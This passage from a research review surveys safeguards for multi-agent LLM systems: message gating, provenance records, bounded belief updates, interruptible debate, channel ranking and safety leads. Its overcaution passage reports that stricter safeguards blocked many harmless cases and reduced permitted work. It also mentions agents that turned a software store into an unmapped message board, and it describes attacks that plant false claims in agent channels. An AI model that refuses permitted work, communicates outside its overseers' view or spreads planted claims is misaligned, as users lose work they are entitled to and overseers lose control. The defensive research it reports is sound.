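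Farr and colleagues compared four protocols:

- Agents sent nothing.
- At every step, each agent sent its best guess and how uncertain it was.
- At every step, each agent sent its five most likely cells with their probabilities, and how uncertain it was.
- Agents sent the same five cells, but only when their uncertainty had changed enough since their last message.

They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when all cells are equally likely and zero when the agent is certain. If *b(c)* is the probability that an agent gives to cell *c*, then

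H = −Σ b(c) ln b(c)

The gate let a message through when

|H now − H at the last message| ≥ 0.20

An agent would pass this threshold by narrowing 100 equally likely cells down to about 82, for example. In the last two protocols, a reader combined the probabilities m_j(c) that it received from each sender *j* with its own, and then rescaled the results to add up to 1:

new b(c) ∝ b(c) + Σ_j w_j m_j(c)

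w_j = (1/H_j) / Σ_i (1/H_i), up to a maximum of 0.8

Messages from more certain senders, meaning those with lower entropy, received more weight. If three senders had entropies of 1, 4 and 4, the first would get two thirds of the weight, whether or not it was right.

In the results table, "false agreement" means that a run failed even though the agents' beliefs were nearly the same. The last two columns cover runs in which two agents had to reach the target.

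| What agents sent | Success, two must arrive | Success, three must arrive | Success, all four must arrive | Messages per run | Runs ending in false agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0 | 0% |
| Best guess, every step | 38.8% | 38.8% | 38.5% | 1,856 | 59% |
| Five likely cells, every step | 63.9% | 62.8% | 61.1% | 1,537 | 36% |
| Five likely cells, gated | 73.4% | 72.3% | 69.8% | 19 | 2% |

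The gate cut the number of messages by more than 98% and raised the success rate by 9 to 10 percentage points. When only two agents had to arrive, sending a best guess at every step was no better than sending nothing. Farr and colleagues report a false agreement rate of 99% for the ungated lists of cells, but this is a share of failed runs, and the rate across all runs is about 36%.

They attribute the false agreement to a feedback loop. An agent that becomes confident in a wrong cell sends that belief at every step, and its confidence gives the belief a large weight. Its readers become more confident too and send the belief back, so the group counts the same evidence repeatedly. The gate interrupts the loop because an agent whose uncertainty has not changed sends nothing. When gated agents failed, they usually still disagreed, so some were still searching elsewhere. The gate slowed successful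 runs slightly, from 86 steps to 94 when two agents had to arrive.

Success depended on which messages the gate let through, as well as how many. In a separate test in which three agents had to arrive, a very low threshold of 0.05 cut messages from about 1,605 to 51 per run, but success stayed about the same (61.5%, compared with 62.9% without the gate). At 0.20, agents sent 23 messages and succeeded in 69.5% of runs. At 0.35, they sent 21 and succeeded in 75.5%, though false agreement rose from 9% to 19% of failed runs.

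### How a gate can replace a shorter duration

A gate limits how often agents send messages, but it can also reduce repeated exposure much as closing the channel early would. Without a gate, each of the four agents sent a message to the other three at every step, for a total of 12 messages per step. A typical gated run had 19 messages over 200 steps, fewer than the ungated channel carried in two steps.

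A gate has an advantage over a two-step window because it lets agents share a discovery whenever they make it, so nobody has to choose the two steps in advance. A window at the start would have closed before any agent found the target, and one at the end would have opened too late for the others to reach it.

If a gate lets each finding appear on a message board only once, posts also need to stay up longer. In the simulation, every message went straight to all the agents, but agents see a post on a board only if they read the board while the post is up. If they read it in only a fifth of rounds, a post that lasts one round reaches 20% of them. Without a gate, repeated posts of the same finding would make up for short lifetimes.

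Gating worked in this simulation partly because the agents' senses never failed. They always recognised the target when it was in view, so their uncertainty fell most sharply when they had actually found it. A language-model agent can become certain because of a mistake, and under these rules its message would pass the gate and receive the greatest weight.

Entropy would also be a poor test for corrections, because it measures how confident an agent is regardless of which answer it favors. Suppose agent B is 90% confident that a file contains 46 duplicates, then recounts and becomes 90% confident that there are 40. If the remaining probability is spread the same way, B's entropy is unchanged and the gate blocks the correction. A gate for language-model agents should therefore let through any change of answer and any evidence that is not already on the channel. It would also need a way to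 detect these, since such agents do not normally keep a list of probabilities for the software to read.

### What a short window loses

Removing rounds of communication to stop an error from spreading might also keep agents from sharing evidence against it. How much a group loses depends on the kind of problem.

In the simplest search task that Zheng and colleagues studied, each shared result eliminates a larger fraction of the wrong hypotheses as the search goes on. Their formula for the growth of wrong hypotheses makes it possible to compare different sharing windows over three rounds, for agents that each hear from eight others. The calculation leaves out the hypotheses that agents eliminate on their own and assumes that they share only results from the current round.

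| When agents share results | Wrong hypotheses after three rounds, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| Never | 8 times |
| First round only | 4.8 times |
| Third round only | 1.5 times |
| All three rounds | 0.3 times |

Only continuous sharing reduces the number of wrong hypotheses. If the agents can share in just one round, the last round is best, so a channel that opens immediately and closes early would be the worst option except for having no channel.

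An early window suits other searches better. When someone is tracing a fault to one part of a system, ruling out a part gives no information about the rest. If each step divides the remaining possibilities in two, the chance that a shared result eliminates a given wrong hypothesis falls from 50% in the first round to 25% and then 12.5%. Closing the window early loses less in these searches, although wrong hypotheses keep multiplying. In a task where each step depends on the previous result, a short window adds no time, because sharing could not have shortened the sequence.

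Agents also lose less from a short sharing window when they cannot check unfinished work. On the command-line tasks that Park and colleagues studied, the available feedback could be a poor guide to which unfinished solution was better, and pairs of communicating agents did no better than two separate attempts. Those pairs would probably have lost little if the channel had closed early.

A designer could close the channel after several rounds without new evidence instead of at a fixed time. This would keep it open while a search is still producing results. But a quiet period can mean that everyone has accepted the same error, and an agent that rechecks the answer later would find the channel closed. Agents therefore need a way to send corrections to every other agent after ordinary sharing ends.

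## What can timing controls not do, and what must accompany them?

Timing controls can't rule out four kinds of failure, whatever onset and duration a designer chooses. An agent can post a false claim while the channel is open. All the agents can make the same mistake because they share a model. Agents can communicate through a channel the designer doesn't know about. An agent can also discover a danger while the channel is closed. Researchers have proposed measures that address parts of this problem and have tested some of them, mostly on small models.

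### Recording where a claim came from

When a false claim appears during the sharing period, the agents reading it need to know what supports it. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether a provenance record stops agents from distorting claims. They passed statements that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts along a chain of five agents, each of which summarised the statement in turn. In one version, agents received only the previous summary. In the other, they also received the claim's source, evidence and history, and a label showing whether anything supported it.

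When all five agents used the same model, 97.0% of claims kept their original meaning to the end of the chain with the record, compared with 62.7% without it. Part of this difference may come from the format. Agents with the record had to return the claim in its own field of a structured form, which may have encouraged them to copy it. The record also does not test whether a claim is true, so a false claim would reach the last agent as intact as a true one.

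A system therefore needs a rule for using the record. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* compared several rules for admitting claims to a memory shared by six agents. The choice of rule matters because a separate agent that relied on the memory repeated an uncontested false belief in 97 to 99% of tests. Requiring two independent sources kept out most false claims but an even larger share of true ones. A rule that admitted only recent, uncontradicted claims from sources labelled authoritative worked better. With this rule, the separate agent gave the false answer in 6 to 9% of tests, compared with 22 to 47% under the other rules that let it answer regularly. But the rule also kept out more than half of the true claims, and it depends on sources being labelled correctly.

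Many existing systems could not apply such rules. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace evidence, notes that long-term memories often provide little help in tracing an entry's source or checking whether it is still valid.

### Limiting how far one message can change a belief

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose keeping an agent's beliefs in a record outside the model. By "belief" they mean a stored commitment that guides later actions. A language model first turns each incoming message into a proposed change, with the evidence for it. Software then traces that evidence to its origin, so that several posts with one source count once. Finally, the software accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for checking or rejects it. The largest change it allows is

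B = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

Here *Q* is the quality of the evidence, *u* is the uncertainty about the claim, and *r* measures how far the message relies on pressure, such as repetition or urgency. All three run from 0 to 1, and η sets the scale. If η is 1, a message with good evidence and little pressure (*Q* = 0.9, *u* = 0.2, *r* = 0.1) can change a belief by up to 0.65, while one with weak evidence and strong pressure (*Q* = 0.3, *u* = 0.5, *r* = 0.6) can change it by at most 0.06. The software also keeps a running total so many small changes cannot add up to more than the evidence supports.

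Much of this is still a proposal, but Li and colleagues tested a prototype with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. In 240 attacks over four rounds, the unprotected agent accepted 74 unsafe changes. A list of approved sources reduced this to 24, and the full system reduced it to zero without blocking any of 219 legitimate changes, which included corrections. When the researchers removed both the tracing of common sources and the running total, the agent again accepted 74 unsafe changes. The attacks were the kinds these two checks target, and none used a forged provenance record.

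### Interrupting a false explanation

Readers may absorb a long argument before anyone objects to its first premise. In *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate*, Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in debates among three agents. Each speaker wrote a complete statement, but the software revealed it one sentence at a time. After every sentence, the other two agents chose whether to listen or interrupt, and rated the urgency of speaking from 0 to 9. The interrupter with the highest rating took over, and the software discarded the rest of the statement.

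The researchers compared this with debates in which speakers always finished speaking, taking turns either in a fixed order or by urgency. All three versions used the same 1,000 exam questions and the same starting answers, some right and some wrong. The table shows how often the majority's final answer was right.

| Starting answers | Fixed order | Order set by urgency | Interruptions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
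| One right, two wrong | 37.2% | 43.7% | 49.5% |
| Two right, one wrong | 68.7% | 73.8% | 79.2% |

Interruptions helped in both cases. But in the second row, a vote before the debate would have been right every time, so interruptions only reduced the harm from debating. They also became less useful as the debate went on. Between about 300 and 350 tokens into a 500-token debate, interruptions by agents with wrong answers changed minds more often than interruptions by agents with right answers.

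The study used one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. On a message board, software could imitate the method by showing an argument's premises first and holding back the rest until readers have had a chance to object, but this is untested.

### Finding errors through disagreement

*ExComm* (2026) describes a way to find errors without letting agents read one another's work. Four agents work separately and keep notes of what they believe. After each step, a checker searches the notes for claims that cannot all be true, investigates them with tools such as web search or code, and sends the result only to the agents involved. The software adds this result to their notes without deleting the original claim, which gives an agent a chance to recover if the checker is wrong. A second component redirects agents whose plans have become too similar.

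On mathematics problems and general research tasks, this system raised the average accuracy of teams based on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 46.2%, compared with 40.5% for the best alternative. The agents corrected 38.7% of their errors before answering, compared with 18.5% when they worked separately. But the checker may have contributed little to these corrections. On one mathematics test, the correction rate rose from 32.6% to only 33.6% with the checker, then to 50.6% when the researchers added the component that keeps plans different.

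The checker looks mainly for conflicts between agents' beliefs, and some errors produce no conflict. In 5.6% of errors on the mathematics problems and 13.6% on the research tasks, other agents held the same false belief. In about another fifth of errors, no other agent had a relevant belief. A late start does not help with a shared error either. Finding one requires a check that doesn't rely on the agents' shared judgment, such as a reliable test, a different model or a person who reviews a sample.

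### Guarding the channels that matter most

Guarding every channel that agents can use may be expensive, and a guard can block useful messages. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, rank channels by how much damage a false message on each would do. For each channel *e*, the score is an average of eight ranks:

MESA(e) = (1/8) × Σ r_f(e)

Each r_f(e) is the channel's rank on one measure, scaled from 0 to 1 so that higher means riskier. Six measures describe the channel's place in the network, such as whether messages have another route. The other two measure how much accuracy falls in trial runs without an attacker when the researchers remove the channel or replace its messages with empty text.

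In the main test, agents with different roles decided on customer requests such as refunds. The researchers planted false information in one channel at a time, and a detector compared messages on the guarded channels with the other evidence available to the agent reading them.

| Channels guarded | Attacks prevented | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| The fifth ranked highest by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% |
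| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Guarding the highest-ranked fifth of channels prevented almost as many attacks as guarding every channel, but even full coverage missed about two thirds of attacks. The ranking is also less useful when all agents have the same information, because they can check a false message against what they already know.

MESA needs a map of the channels, so it would not have ranked the software store that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board. A check at the point of action, such as payment software that itself confirms an approval before releasing a payment, could cover this gap because it works whichever channel misled the agent. This is an inference from how such checks work, and the MESA experiments did not test it.

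### When a warning cannot wait

An emergency route would let an agent send a warning while the ordinary channel is closed. The closest evidence for such a route is the interruptions in the debate experiment, but the channel in that experiment was already open. The interruptions also relied on each agent's own rating of urgency, which nobody has shown to be accurate.

Urgency is a poor reason to believe a message, and it counts as pressure in the formula for belief changes. This creates a problem in real emergencies, when accurate warnings are also urgent. With the same good evidence as before, raising *r* from 0.1 to 0.8 cuts the largest allowed change in belief from 0.65 to 0.14.

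False alarms are a further problem. Suppose 2% of tasks contain a real danger, and agents send a warning in 90% of those tasks and in 5% of safe ones. The share of warnings that are real is then

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27%

Readers should not accept a warning as true on these odds, but ignoring it could be disastrous. A better rule is that a warning pauses the risky action and starts a check. A real warning then works even if no other agent believes it, and a false alarm causes some delay.

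### Why naming a safety lead worked better than a group chat

Warnings and corrections help only if an agent acts on them. In the hospital software experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, programs built by single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than programs built by teams, averaged over five Claude models. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed missed cases and tried to fix them. The researchers only observed these behaviours, so the result does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

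The table shows how much four changes improved on the basic team, in percentage points of cases caught.

| Change | Average gain | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | −2.8 to 54.2 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 to 53.5 |
| One programmer as safety lead | 26.4 | −0.6 to 78.9 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 10.9 to 84.2 |

A group chat let agents raise problems, but it did not make any one of them responsible for the finished program. Mutual critique also failed to close the gap reliably, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible did not help enough either. The safety lead, by contrast, had to make sure that the complete program met the safety goal and could edit any file to do so. The specification appears to have worked differently, by making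 the programmers more cautious in their own parts.

On a second task, in which a news recommender had to limit misinformation, a safety lead alone closed only 1.5 points of the 12.4-point gap to single-agent performance. The lead and specification together closed 8.5 points. The combination is therefore more dependable than the lead alone, but it does not always restore single-agent performance.

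### One design, step by step

Suppose the five agents from the earlier example must now delete the duplicate records as well as count them. There are 40 duplicates, but A's list of 46 includes six pairs of records that belong to different people. One organisation controls all the agents and everywhere they can write. This matters because an organisation can no longer impose controls on the whole system once other organisations' agents take part (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*).

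1. Before work starts, the designer writes a safety specification that forbids deletions without a working backup. Agent B becomes the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the plan.
2. In the private phase, each agent searches the whole file and saves its list, with evidence for every pair. The board is closed, and the software blocks all deletions.
3. A checker compares the lists and finds six pairs that only A included. It examines the original records and adds the result to all five agents' notes.
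4. The board opens for two rounds. Every post names its author and evidence, and states whether the author checked the claim or is repeating it, a distinction that Yan and colleagues recommend. The software groups repeats under the original post.
5. Ordinary posts expire when the board closes. Corrections restate the error, go directly to every agent and stay available until the last deletion.
6. B tests the final list against the specification, and only then does the software allow deletions.

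The emergency route stays open throughout. If D discovers during the private phase that last night's backup failed, it sends a warning that identifies the relevant log, and deletions stay blocked until B has checked that log. The warning form has no space for a count, so the agents' answers remain separate.

If all five agents make A's mistake, the checker finds no conflict and B may approve the wrong list. A person could examine ten randomly chosen pairs from the 46. The chance that this sample includes at least one of the six errors is

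1 − C(40, 10) / C(46, 10) = 79%

### Which parts have evidence behind them

| Part of the design | Evidence from language-model agents | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Private first phase | Voting on separate answers was usually more accurate than debate | That it reduces unsafe acts |
| Short sharing window | Small models agreed less on mathematics problems after less exposure | That it contains a planted false claim |
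| Sourced claims | Claims changed less along a chain of agents | That readers make safer decisions |
| Checker for disagreements | Teams were more accurate and corrected more errors | That it works alongside a shared board |
| Longer-lived corrections | None | The whole measure, which rests on a calculation and on database practice |
| Emergency route | Interruptions made debates more accurate | That warnings can safely bypass a closed channel |
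| Safety lead and specification | Teams usually built safer software | That they work alongside timing rules |

The parts could also interfere with one another. If evidence expires with the post that cites it, a later reader cannot check the claim, so the software must keep evidence longer than posts. Agents might also misuse the emergency route to share ordinary opinions early, so the designer should log every warning and count how many turn out to be about a real problem.

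### What to measure

To measure false beliefs, the designer can privately ask each agent at several points what it believes, and record which false posts it has read. The shared-memory benchmark separates exposure to a falsehood from its adoption. The distinction matters because a shorter communication window can reduce exposure, but agents that accept a falsehood they read need better evidence or a better check.

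Evaluators should count unsafe acts as a share of the opportunities to commit them. Rare disasters may not show up in the average, so Srinivasan and colleagues also reported results near the worst tenth of runs.

Time to correction starts with the first false post. It has at least two possible end points: when a correction appears, and when each agent stops relying on the claim. The designer should also count the irreversible actions agents take in between. Agents that never stop relying on the claim need a separate count, because leaving them out of the average would make corrections look faster than they are.

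Lost useful work includes unfinished tasks, rejected true claims and extra cost. Zhu argues for measuring this loss alongside safety, because instructions that made agents safer also made them complete less permitted work. In a test of the belief-update prototype with deceptive requests, a stricter threshold cut the share of unsafe responses that got through from 6.7% to 1.8%, but raised the share of harmless cases blocked from 3.0% to 18.7%.

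To learn which parts of the design are worth keeping, the designer can plant the same false claim in repeated runs and remove one part at a time. Some runs should contain a true claim instead, because otherwise a system that rejects everything would look perfectly safe.
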